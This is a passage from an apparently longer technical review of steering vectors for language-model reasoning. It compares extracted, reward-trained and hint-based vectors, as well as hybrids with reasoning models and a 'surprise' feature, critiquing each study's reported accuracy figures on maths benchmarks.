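Li, Wang and colleagues also tested a vector made without subtracting the run that had no chain of thought. They added the average activation at the answer tokens after a worked solution, which includes anything those answers have in common. This scored 58.5% on average with Qwen, against 58.8% with the subtraction, and 56.0% against 55.8% with Llama. The subtraction made almost no measurable difference, though it should be essential if the vector captures the effect of a chain of thought.

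The derivation also implies that the natural place to add the vector is the output of the attention heads. Doing so worked slightly worse for Qwen, with averages of 58.2% for extracted vectors and 57.9% for trained ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the useful change in the activations is broad and doesn't depend on particular heads.

They did find that vectors extracted from the model's own solutions worked about as well as those extracted from solutions written by people. This fits elicitation, because the human solutions evidently added nothing that the model's own lacked. They also moved vectors between datasets. A GSM8K vector raised Qwen's score on harder MATH problems from 47.9% to 48.6%, and an MMLU-Pro vector raised it to 48.5%. They suggest that the second result may reflect a general ability to break problems down, which is too generous a reading of six more correct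 answers in 1,000.

### Why a layer-14 vector does harm

The effect of the extracted vectors depends heavily on the layer. Averaged over all layers, the steered model scores below the unsteered one. The vectors tend to help in early and late layers but do little or cause harm in middle layers. On GSM8K, Qwen scores 74.6% unsteered, 78.2% with a vector extracted from and added at layer 6, and 66.3% with one at layer 14.

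Li, Wang and colleagues explain this by dividing the model into three stages. Early layers take in the text, middle layers do the reasoning, and late layers put the result into words. The middle layers would therefore hold the content specific to each problem, eᵢ, and averaging over problems would discard most of it in those layers.

They offer three pieces of evidence. PCA on activations from 500 examples needs more components to describe the middle layers than the others. On t-SNE plots, which draw high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep neighbours together, the middle layers form scattered clusters. Swapping vectors between layers suggests that the problem is the vector rather than where they add it. The layer-6 vector gives 75.3% at layer 14, while the layer-14 vector gives 63.8% at layer 6.

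The first two findings show how widely the activations spread, but not whether the steps move them in a common direction. Widely scattered points could all shift by (3,0), and the average shift would then match each point's shift exactly. A better test of a common direction would be Braun's measure, the cosine between each problem's difference and the mean difference, computed at each layer.

The swap is better evidence, but it doesn't entirely rule out location as a factor. The layer-6 vector adds 3.6 points at its own layer and only 0.7 at layer 14, so it is harmless there but not much use. Activations also tend to grow through the layers, so the layer-14 vector may be too large for layer 6. Size doesn't explain all of the harm, though. When the researchers reduced the coefficient of a harmful layer-17 vector from 1 to 0.2 on harder MATH problems, accuracy still stayed below the baseline.

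Layer 15 fits the explanation worst. A vector there scores 77.6% on GSM8K, 11 points more than one at layer 14, although only one layer's update separates them. The best layer also changes between datasets without any clear pattern. The researchers attribute such jumps to noise from individual examples. That is plausible, but if noise can make adjacent layers differ this much, three broad stages explain only part of the curve. The evidence is stronger for the modest claim that averages from many middle layers are poor steering vectors than for the account of where reasoning happens.

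The trained vectors look steadier, with accuracy peaking in the first layers and staying near or slightly above the baseline in later ones. This is partly a result of how they were trained. Strong training in middle or late layers made accuracy collapse, so for Qwen the researchers used a learning rate 50 times lower after the first four layers. Weakly trained vectors change the model little, so its accuracy stays close to the baseline.

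### Starting a chain with one push

Steering is much better at getting a model to start reasoning in steps than at improving one that already does, which is what CoT Vectors have to do. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue that the average difference in activations between step-by-step and direct answers reflects formatting and length as well as reasoning. They instead use a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, and look for features whose activity at the first generated token changes when the prompt asks for steps.

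They found the features with 1,000 GSM8K training questions and chose the layer, feature and strength on validation data. They told the model to answer directly and changed the chosen feature only at the first generated token. For a single feature, this amounts to adding a multiple of one direction at that token. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions answered correctly.

| Model | Direct | Direct, steered | Step-by-step prompt | Prompt, steered |
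|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 92.8 |

These are large gains for one change at one token. They could come entirely from a rise in q, the chance that a model writes out its steps. If those steps are as good as prompted ones, Llama-3.1-8B must have written them out on about (73.3 − 24.5) / (79.3 − 24.5), or 89%, of the problems, and Gemma-3-12B on about 71%.

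When the prompt already asks for steps, the same steering adds 4.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.7 for Gemma-3-4B, but changes the other four models' scores by only −0.1 to 1.4 points. For most of these models, then, steering has the same effect as the prompt and adds little to it. Its practical advantage is shorter answers, with steered Llama-3.1-8B averaging 83 tokens per answer, compared with 234 under the prompt.

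He and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed steering with the plain average difference, which sometimes failed altogether. Suppressing the chosen features also lowered accuracy under a step-by-step prompt, which suggests that the features affect more than the format.

Longer answers did not help on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Steering changed accuracy by between −9.1 and +3.0 points, and the step-by-step prompt lowered it for all six models. Prompted answers from the two Qwen models averaged about 510 tokens and varied very little in length, which suggests that a length limit cut most of them off.

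### Base models and the case against a fixed strength

A base model often answers a question directly even when it is capable of working through it, because nobody has trained it to show its steps. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (AAAI, 2026), Wang, Ma and Xu try to bring out those steps without changing the prompt. They reject the usual fixed steering strength because it is the same however far an activation is from the desired state, so it can push some activations too far and others not far enough. Fixed-strength steering also has no objective that determines when to stop, and nothing keeps the steered activations close to those the model normally produces, so the text can deteriorate.

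Wang and colleagues instead train a small classifier f to judge from an activation whether the model is reasoning in steps. They sampled Mistral-7B's responses to GSM8K training problems, and GPT-4 sorted them into correct solutions with explicit steps and answers that were direct or irrelevant. While a model generates text, the method checks the activation h₀ at each token. If f gives it a probability below 0.5, the method searches for a nearby activation h that increases

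log f(h) − λ·½‖h − h₀‖²

The first term rewards activations that look like step-by-step reasoning, and the second penalises distance from the original activations. The search takes up to 200 small steps, with some random noise, and stops once f exceeds 0.9. The change differs at every token, so the method no longer uses a fixed steering vector.

The researchers compared the new method with fixed vectors at a strength of 1. In the results below, the best fixed vector was always the weight vector of a logistic regression trained to separate the two kinds of response. Each cell gives the percentage correct for the unsteered model, that fixed vector and the new method, in that order.

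| Base model | GSM8K | MultiArith (short arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 / 15.9 / 17.2 | 15.6 / 18.9 / 23.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 / 26.8 / 28.8 | 30.6 / 39.7 / 45.1 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3 / 50.9 / 51.3 | 89.0 / 90.3 / 91.7 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 / 6.5 / 6.7 | 7.8 / 13.8 / 16.7 |

On GSM8K, the fixed vector achieved about three quarters of the new method's improvement for Mistral and 70% for Gemma, though the paper calls the gains from fixed vectors marginal. The paper also gives Mistral's score with the new method as 17.24% in one table and 18.24% in two others, a one-point difference that is nearly as large as the new method's lead over the fixed vector. The lead is larger on MultiArith.

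The argument about strength is more convincing. As the researchers increased the coefficient of the logistic-regression vector, accuracy rose until the coefficient reached about 2, then fell below the unsteered score as the text became incoherent. They report that even at its best coefficient, the fixed vector did worse than their method.

Accuracy also rose with the amount of visible reasoning. As the classifier's target for Mistral rose from 0.5 to 0.99, GPT-4o's rating of the reasoning in its answers went from 0.16 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GSM8K accuracy went from 13.6% to 18.5%. Most answers evidently still had few steps. The comparison doesn't include a prompt that asks for steps or shows examples, which might have a much larger effect. Hong and colleagues' unsteered version of Mistral-7B scored 35.1% on the same benchmark.

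Wang and colleagues say that their method can unlock reasoning a model acquired in pre-training but cannot add any. Phi-1.5, the weakest of the four models on GSM8K, gained only one point on it, as we would expect if they are right. A more direct test would be to check whether repeated sampling from the unsteered models solves the problems that the steered models solved, but they don't report this.

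## Steering vectors trained by reward

Nearly all the steering vectors so far reproduce a model's state in a particular situation, such as when it is solving easy problems or has just read a worked solution. Researchers consider accuracy only afterwards, when they pick a layer and a coefficient. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) instead trained vectors directly to make a model's own solutions correct. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. A program scores each attempt by comparing its final answer with the correct one.

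### One vector per layer

The researchers freeze every weight and add one steering vector s at the end of each layer, so that each token's activation h becomes h + s. The vectors start at zero, which leaves the model as it was. The model then writes several solutions to a training problem. A solution earns a reward r of 1 if it gives the correct answer in a marked box, and 0 otherwise. If b is the average reward for that problem, each solution has the advantage

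a = r − b

Training adjusts the vectors to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four solutions is right, the average reward b is 0.25, so the right solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem doesn't change the vectors. Training can therefore only strengthen solutions that the model already finds sometimes, although the range of solutions it finds may widen during training.

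The method is called "bias-only adaptation" because a constant added inside a neural network is known as a bias. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so the method trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.0016% of the model. It trains about 100,000 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B and about 245,000 for Qwen2.5-14B. Training so few numbers cuts the memory that the training algorithm needs for its own records from 13.8 gigabytes to 240 kilobytes in the largest model. Training still takes a lot of computation because the model has to write solutions during training. Even Qwen2.5-1.5B took about nine hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

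### Results on six benchmarks

Sinii and colleagues trained vectors for seven models on DeepScaleR, a large set of maths problems. For comparison, they trained all the weights of each model with the same kind of reward. The six tests were MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath (university-level questions). Each cell gives the percentage correct for the unsteered, steered and fully trained versions, in that order.

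| Model | Average of six tests | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 / 23.2 / 22.7 | 0.9 / 57.5 / 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 / 36.4 / 37.1 | 45.9 / 74.7 / 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 / 42.3 / 41.3 | 61.7 / 80.0 / 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1 / 33.9 / 33.6 | 32.2 / 70.8 / 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 / 43.3 / 43.5 | 52.2 / 79.9 / 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 / 26.1 / 26.1 | 52.3 / 58.7 / 58.0 |
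| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 / 9.1 / 11.5 | 11.2 / 25.7 / 29.8 |

The steered version's average score on the six tests came within about a point of the fully trained version's for every model except the Llama base model, where steering recovered roughly 70% of the gain. These improvements are far larger than any that extracted vectors have produced on competition problems.

Some of the improvement is in how the model presents its answers. In a related experiment, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.1% on GSM8K without steering and 70.4% with it. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 49.0% without steering in tests by Hong and colleagues, so the 1.1% must mostly reflect a failure to answer in the required form. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could already present answers properly, gained only 6.4 points on MATH-500. That is still about twice the best gain from an extracted vector on the same model in RealControlBench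 (3.2 points).

The scores also depend on how the models pick their tokens. The unsteered models always took the most probable token, while the trained ones sampled tokens according to their probabilities, as they had during training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up study by Sinii and colleagues, also reports scores for unsteered models that sample. Unsteered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 21.5% when it took the most probable token but only 11.7% when it sampled. Steering raised the sampled score to 25.8%, a gain of 14.1 points, but always taking the most probable token would have gained 9.8 of those points without any training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it would have gained 10.5 of 28.6 points. Much of the effect of reward training is therefore to make the model less likely to depart from a solution it already favours.

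Results from Qwen models need extra caution because other researchers have found that random or incorrect rewards can also raise these models' scores on standard maths tests, while doing little for Llama-3.1-8B. One suspected cause is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Memorised answers can't explain all of the gains, though, because steering raised Qwen2.5-14B's score from 3.3% to 15.4% on AIME 2025, which took place after the Qwen2.5 models came out. Full training raised it to 12.1%.

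"Fully trained" also refers only to the researchers' own training runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, they list models that other groups trained with reinforcement learning, which scored between 78.2% and 82.2% on MATH-500, compared with 74.7% for the steered model. A Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 88.1%.

### What a small parameter count can prove

Sinii and colleagues suggest that recovering the performance with so small an intervention supports earlier findings that reinforcement learning only amplifies reasoning a base model already has. A hundred thousand numbers, added in the same way at every token, seem far too few to hold the skill of solving olympiad problems, so the frozen weights must have held it already.

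In an appendix, Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a steering vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. They then present the scores as direct evidence for that assumption, which is circular. Their abstract makes a more careful claim, only that the results lower the number of trained parameters known to be enough for this kind of reasoning.

The vectors' 131,072 numbers take up about 262 kilobytes at 16 bits each. That is too little for a library of theorems and worked examples, though written instructions for long division fit in a few hundred bytes. The vectors are therefore unlikely to store a great deal of new knowledge, but they could still add a new procedure.

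Even a single number can change what a network computes. Take a unit that receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and switches on when

x + y + b > 0

With b = −0.5, the unit switches on if either input is 1, so it computes "or". With b = −1.5, it switches on only if both are 1, so it computes "and". The weights on x and y are the same in both cases. One could say that "and" was already available in the unit or that changing b created it, and the number of changed parameters doesn't show which description is right. A steering vector can shift thousands of such thresholds in later layers at once.

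A constant vector may also match full training because reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. In that case, the match wouldn't show that steering can carry new abilities. A harder test would use a set-up where training the weights has been shown to add ability, such as the staged training after which Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved puzzles it had failed 128 times each. If steering vectors trained the same way also solved those puzzles, that would be strong evidence against the claim that they only amplify existing abilities.

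Sinii and colleagues also trained four smaller sets of models on GSM8K or MATH alone and added a comparison with LoRA, whose small trained matrices make the change depend on the token. When they trained and tested on GSM8K, steering trailed full training by 5.1 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 6.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, while LoRA trailed full training by only 1.1 to 2.4 points. The researchers conclude that steering is limited by adding the same vector everywhere. LoRA usually closes most of the gap, but their claim that it always closes the gap is overstated. Steering did better than full training when Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH, scoring 48.7% against 40.8%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of trained parameters, which leaves less room to overfit to GSM8K.

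Pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k tries, would be better evidence of which skills the model already had. The paper reports pass@1 on the three larger tests and the average score over 32 samples on the other three. That average can be much lower than pass@32. A model that solved every problem on exactly one of its 32 tries would average 3.1% but have a pass@32 of 100%.

The evidence does not include the unsteered model's pass@k on the problems that steering fixes. Measuring it would require a prompt that makes the unsteered model box its answers, since formatting failures would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

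### What one vector at one layer does

Training a vector at every layer makes it hard to see which layers matter. In the follow-up, Sinii and colleagues therefore trained a vector at only one layer, repeating the run for each layer. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% on the six tests. One vector at layer 14 raised this to 40.0%, and one at layer 16 to 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for vectors at all 28 layers and 43.8% for full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best single vector, at layer 9, reached 24.7%, compared with 25.8% for vectors at all layers. Picking the best layer by its test score inflates these figures slightly, but the neighbouring layers did nearly as well.

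The layer-14 result casts doubt on one explanation for the failures of CoT Vectors. In the same Qwen model, a vector extracted from worked solutions and added at layer 14 had lowered GSM8K accuracy by eight points. CoT Vectors argued that middle layers hold content too specific for an average to capture. The tests differ, but a constant vector in the middle of this model clearly can help. The averaging was probably the problem, because it keeps whatever the examples have in common, useful or not, while training by reward keeps only what leads to right answers.

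The last layer is the easiest to understand, because after it the model only converts activations into token probabilities. If u_a and u_b are the lists of numbers the model uses to score tokens a and b, and we ignore a final rescaling step, adding s changes the log odds between them by

(u_a − u_b) · s

The vector shifts the log odds of the favoured token by the same amount at every position. As with the persona questions, a constant shift barely changes the probability of a very unlikely outcome, so the vector matters mainly where the token already had a reasonable chance of being chosen.

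In Qwen, that token is "To", and the increase is concentrated at the start of the answer, where "To" might open a sentence such as "To find the total". This explains why appending "To" to the prompt recovers most of the last-layer gain. In Llama, the last-layer vector mostly promotes "Step". When the model always took the most probable token, putting "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also disturbs every later token.

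The result from a last-layer vector is much better evidence than the parameter count that steering elicits ability the model already has. Such a vector can't change how the model processes a given text, only which token it picks next, so the mathematical ability must come from the unchanged weights. The vector raised Qwen's score from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half of the improvement from full training. Much of that gain comes from less random sampling, since always taking the most probable token gives 24.8% without steering.

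Vectors at earlier layers produce larger gains, but how they work is less obvious. One layer from the end, the Qwen vector works mainly through the feed-forward part of the final layer, which processes each token separately, and hardly changes which earlier tokens the model attends to. The researchers showed this by adding the vector after the attention step instead of before it, which kept over half of the gain. A vector trained for that position scored 38.8%, at least as high as the original. Besides "To", the vector promotes words about the process, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", along with line breaks and the marks that begin comments in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the process words keep the model from finishing too soon. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single attention head accounted for the rest.

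In Qwen, vectors trained at early and later layers must reach similar scores in different ways, because an early vector does not turn into a later layer's vector as it passes through the network. The researchers tested this by comparing activations with and without steering at each layer after the injection. One layer later, the shift caused by steering still pointed in much the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It became less uniform further on, though the similarity stayed above 0.3. At those later layers, the shift was almost perpendicular to the vectors trained there.

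Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect, as the hundreds of vectors for writing code had shown. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be perpendicular to the original ones, but neither did as well as the originals. Vectors from all layers but the last shift the output in similar directions. Their average shifts have cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, compared with about 0.21 with the shift from the last-layer vector.

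In the original study, Sinii and colleagues also interpreted the vectors by finding the tokens whose output directions they most resemble. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the layer-2 vector was closest to programming terms and the names of people and places, the layer-17 vector to words such as "correctness" and "necessity", and the layer-30 vector to "because", "therefore" and "however". The researchers take this to mean that the model checks its steps in the middle layers and links statements together near the end. Such a reading is plausible at layer 30, which is close to the output. At layers 2 and 17, many later layers still process the vector, and the researchers acknowledge that these may change its effect. The layer-17 vector's resemblance to "correctness" is weak evidence that the model is checking its steps.

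### Hints turned into a vector

A model learns nothing from reward training on a problem it always fails. One remedy is to add a hint during training, such as the first half of a correct solution. The model then succeeds often enough to learn, but it may come to rely on hints it won't have in a test. Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, measured this reliance with an existing hint method called QUESTA. Without the hints, pass@8 on the training problems fell by 27.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 10.8 for Qwen3-4B-Base.

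Their own method, ASH, tries to store the general effect of a hint in a steering vector at one layer. At each training step, the model writes four solutions to a problem with the hint and four without it. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector to reduce

loss = −log σ(β(Δ_hint − Δ_plain))

Δ_hint is the amount by which the vector raises the log probability of a solution written with the hint, when the model sees only the plain problem. Δ_plain is the same quantity for a solution written without the hint. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. If β is 1 and the vector raises the log probability of the solution written with the hint by 2 and lowers that of the other solution by 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05.

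After updating the vector, the researchers update the model's weights with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares solutions to the same problem, much like the advantage calculation above. They train the weights on both sets of solutions, with the vector switched off. During testing, the model gets the plain problem with the vector switched on.

ASH is therefore a hybrid. Correct answers shape the weights, but not the vector directly, because Le and colleagues fit the vector to hinted and plain solutions whether or not they are right. In that respect, the vector is more like one extracted from two kinds of prompt than like those Sinii and colleagues trained with the correct answer as the only target.

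The researchers trained four small models on 15,000 maths problems. The maths columns give average pass@8 on AMC, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The last two columns show the vector's effect on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). "ASH weights" means the model trained by ASH with its vector switched off.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | ASH weights | With vector | LiveCodeBench | LogiQA |
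|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.6 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 16.13 → 18.77 | +9.12 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.9 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 55.8 | 30.47 → 33.47 | +7.23 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 13.7 | 17.0 | 18.9 | 22.6 | 5.74 → 8.20 | +4.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.0 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 35.2 | 19.35 → 20.89 | +3.74 |

Most of ASH's lead over GRPO on mathematics comes from the vector, which adds 3.7 to 4.7 points. For the smallest Qwen model, it accounts for nearly all of the lead. ASH also beat the strongest rival hint method by about two points on each model. Some individual gains are small, such as the rise from 19.3% to 23.8% on AIME 2024, which is little more than one problem in 30. But the vector raised pass@8 for every model on all eight tests, including two on university-level science, and chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern.

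On the training problems, the vector restored about half of the points the Qwen models lost without the hint (11.1 of 21.3 for the smaller model and 4.5 of 8.1 for the larger). A fixed vector can't contain the first half of 15,000 solutions, so some of a hint's benefit must come from something general, perhaps the style or level of detail of a good solution. But the models had already been trained on those solutions, and the vector may partly have helped them recall what they had learned.

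Le and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the steered model's accuracy can fall below the hinted model's. If D is the KL divergence between the two models' answers, their expected rewards differ by at most √(2D). Rewards are 0 or 1, so expected rewards can never differ by more than 1, and the bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5. In a 1,000-token solution, that takes an average divergence of only 0.0005 per token. The theorem explains why imitation might help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

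Eight tries are too few to show that steering expanded the models' reasoning capability, which is how the researchers describe the rise in pass@8. If steering raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 5% to 10% per try, pass@8 rises from 34% to 57%, even though the model could already solve it without steering.

Pass@8 is an especially poor measure of reasoning on LogiQA, where each question has four options. Eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time, so a vector could raise the score just by making the answers more varied. The smaller gains on LiveCodeBench are more informative because guessing rarely produces a working program. Le and colleagues fitted the vector to solutions of maths problems, so whatever it adds on coding problems is probably a general way of working, such as planning before writing the answer.

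## Steering habits of reasoning: backtracking, self-dialogue and expert roles

Planning, double-checking and abandoning a failed approach fall between style and skill. They are as easy to spot in text as a formal tone, but they can also change the answer. Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, show these habits often, so researchers have plenty of examples to extract vectors from.

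### A vector for each behaviour

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, extracted steering vectors from three small reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek made these models by distillation, fine-tuning ordinary models on text written by its large reasoning model, R1.

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking. GPT-4o then labelled passages in the models' chains of thought as one of six behaviours: restating the task, deducing, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty and backtracking. Ordinary models restate and deduce about as much as reasoning models do, so the researchers made vectors only for the other four.

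The vector for backtracking is the average activation over backtracking passages minus the overall average activation. The first average also includes the token just before each passage, where the model turns to backtracking. To choose a layer, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much adding the vector just before a labelled passage would change the next-token probabilities. They chose the layer with the largest effect, ignoring the earliest layers, where activations mostly reflect individual words. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviours.

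On 50 new tasks, adding a vector generally increased the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled with the corresponding behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. This does not show whether accuracy changed, because a model that backtracks more often may solve more problems, solve fewer, or only take longer. GPT-4o also labelled the text used to extract the vectors, so the vectors may partly capture phrases that GPT-4o recognises as backtracking, such as "Wait, let me try another way".

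### Borrowing a reasoning model's timing

The same group's next study, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), did measure accuracy. The researchers asked whether a base model already has these habits, so that reasoning training mainly teaches it when to use them.

This time they trained a sparse autoencoder with a very small dictionary on sentences from each reasoning model's chains of thought, instead of choosing the behaviours in advance. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. Another language model then named the categories from typical sentences, with labels such as "problem decomposition" and "performing calculations".

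They then built a hybrid of the two models, which works as follows:

1. The base model and the reasoning model read the same text, and each predicts the next token.
2. If the predictions agree, the hybrid writes that token without steering.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active category.
4. The hybrid adds that category's vector to the base model's activation, about 37% of the way through its layers. A small network sets the strength. The base model then chooses the token.

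To train the vectors, the researchers ran the reasoning model's answers to 9,794 questions through the base model. Wherever the base model would have written a different token, gradient descent adjusted the vectors and the strength network to make the reasoning model's token more likely.

The setup therefore relies on the reasoning model to determine when to steer and which category applies each time, and to provide the training targets. The reasoning model also has to run alongside the base model throughout. The base model keeps its original weights and makes the final choice of each token.

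The last two columns of the table give accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500, each for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model, in that order. "Reward" means that reinforcement learning on the base model produced the reasoning model.

| Base model | Reasoning model's training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reward | 25.0 / 43.2 / 47.0 | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6 | 83%, 95% | 7%, 6% |
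| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reward | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7 | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6 | 71%, 83% | 9%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4 | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6 | 88%, 50% | 7%, 6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reward | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 94%, 60% | 12%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 74.0 / 73.5 / 90.8 | 66.5 / 68.1 / 93.4 | −3%, 6% | 16%, 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 45.6 / 44.0 / 94.3 | 32.3 / 33.1 / 94.0 | −3%, 1% | 18%, 13% |
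| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 77.3 / 81.7 / 97.2 | 63.4 / 69.5 / 97.0 | 22%, 18% | 15%, 13% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 32%, 15% | 23%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both (QwQ-32B) | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 29%, 14% | 29%, 23% |

Across these two tests and a third set of 1,000 MATH problems, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for the reward-trained models. The paper gives 11% for the distilled models, although its figures average about 8% over the three tests. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use habits it already has, while distillation also changes the habits themselves. They accept that poor vectors could also explain the low recovery with distilled models.

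The size of the gap is also uncertain. The smallest distilled model scored 93.4% on MATH-500 here with a 2,048-token limit, but only 60.8% in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* with twice that limit. The two studies sampled and graded answers differently, but 32.6 points is a very large difference for one model on one test.

The base models' scores probably understate what they can do, because they were prompted only to answer the question, while the reasoning models were prompted to reason step by step. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored lower on GSM8K than the 14-billion one (69.5% against 77.3%), which is hard to explain by ability. A better prompt might therefore have closed some of the gap that steering closed.

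The controls are good, though, and show that the vectors and the timing both clearly matter. Each control replaced one part of the method, using the reward-trained pairs with 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Choosing a random category reduced this to between 20% and 28%, and steering at random moments reduced it to −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. With random vectors of the same length, the hybrids did worse than the base models.

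It is less clear that the reasoning model contributes only timing. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few interventions carry too little information to produce correct answers by manipulating tokens. But choosing which 6% of the tokens to steer in a 500-token answer could carry about 160 bits, and choosing among ten categories each time could add another 100, while a three-digit answer needs only about 10 bits. However, these are upper limits, and a fixed vector has no obvious way to specify a number.

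The point at which the two models disagree can still reveal an error. If the base model is about to write the wrong product in a multiplication and the reasoning model would write the right one, steering begins exactly at the mistake. The hybrid may therefore benefit partly from using a second model to detect errors as they happen.

Sinii and colleagues' results with reward-trained vectors suggest that a base model can do without this help. With constant vectors and no second model, Qwen2.5-7B reached 74.7% on MATH-500, close to the hybrid's 75.7%. The studies used different prompts and grading, so the match may be a coincidence. But a constant vector contains no information about timing, so the base model's own weights must have determined when to use each reasoning behavior in that experiment.

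### Amplifying surprise

Reasoning models also write chains of thought that read like conversations, with questions, objections and replies. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured this habit on 8,262 problems, comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-tuned model built on the same base. Adjusted for length, the share of chains of thought with repeated questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1.

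To test whether the habit improves accuracy, they used a sparse autoencoder on layer 15 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They picked one of its 32,768 features, which responds to words such as "Oh!" in conversation. Another language model summarised this feature as a marker of surprise, realization or acknowledgment. They added the feature's direction at every generated token.

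The test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 problems, steering at a strength of 10 raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while a strength of −10 lowered it to 23.8%. Strengths of 15 and −15 also lowered accuracy, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

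Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random features of other kinds, testing each on 16 problems. The conversational features scored 4.2 points higher on average than the others, and the surprise feature scored much higher than both groups, so a general disturbance can't explain the result. It is harder to say whether surprise is special among conversational features, because a score from 16 problems has a standard error of about 11 points and equally good features could have gone unnoticed.

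Steering also made the model check its results more. The average chain of thought contained 5.8 more comparisons between a result and the target, and 0.9 more cases of backtracking. In Countdown, such a comparison often ends one attempt and leads to the next. If attempts were independent, making 2.5 times as many would be enough to raise accuracy from 27.1% to about 55%:

1 − (1 − 0.271)^2.5 ≈ 0.55

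Persistence alone could therefore double the score without any improvement in arithmetic. Kim and colleagues' statistical model is evidence against this, because in it checking and three related strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. However, that estimate depends on a language model's counts of those strategies.

The scoring may also accept invalid answers. As the paper describes it, an answer is correct if its value matches the target, so one that uses a number twice, which the game forbids, might pass.

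### Subtracting reflection

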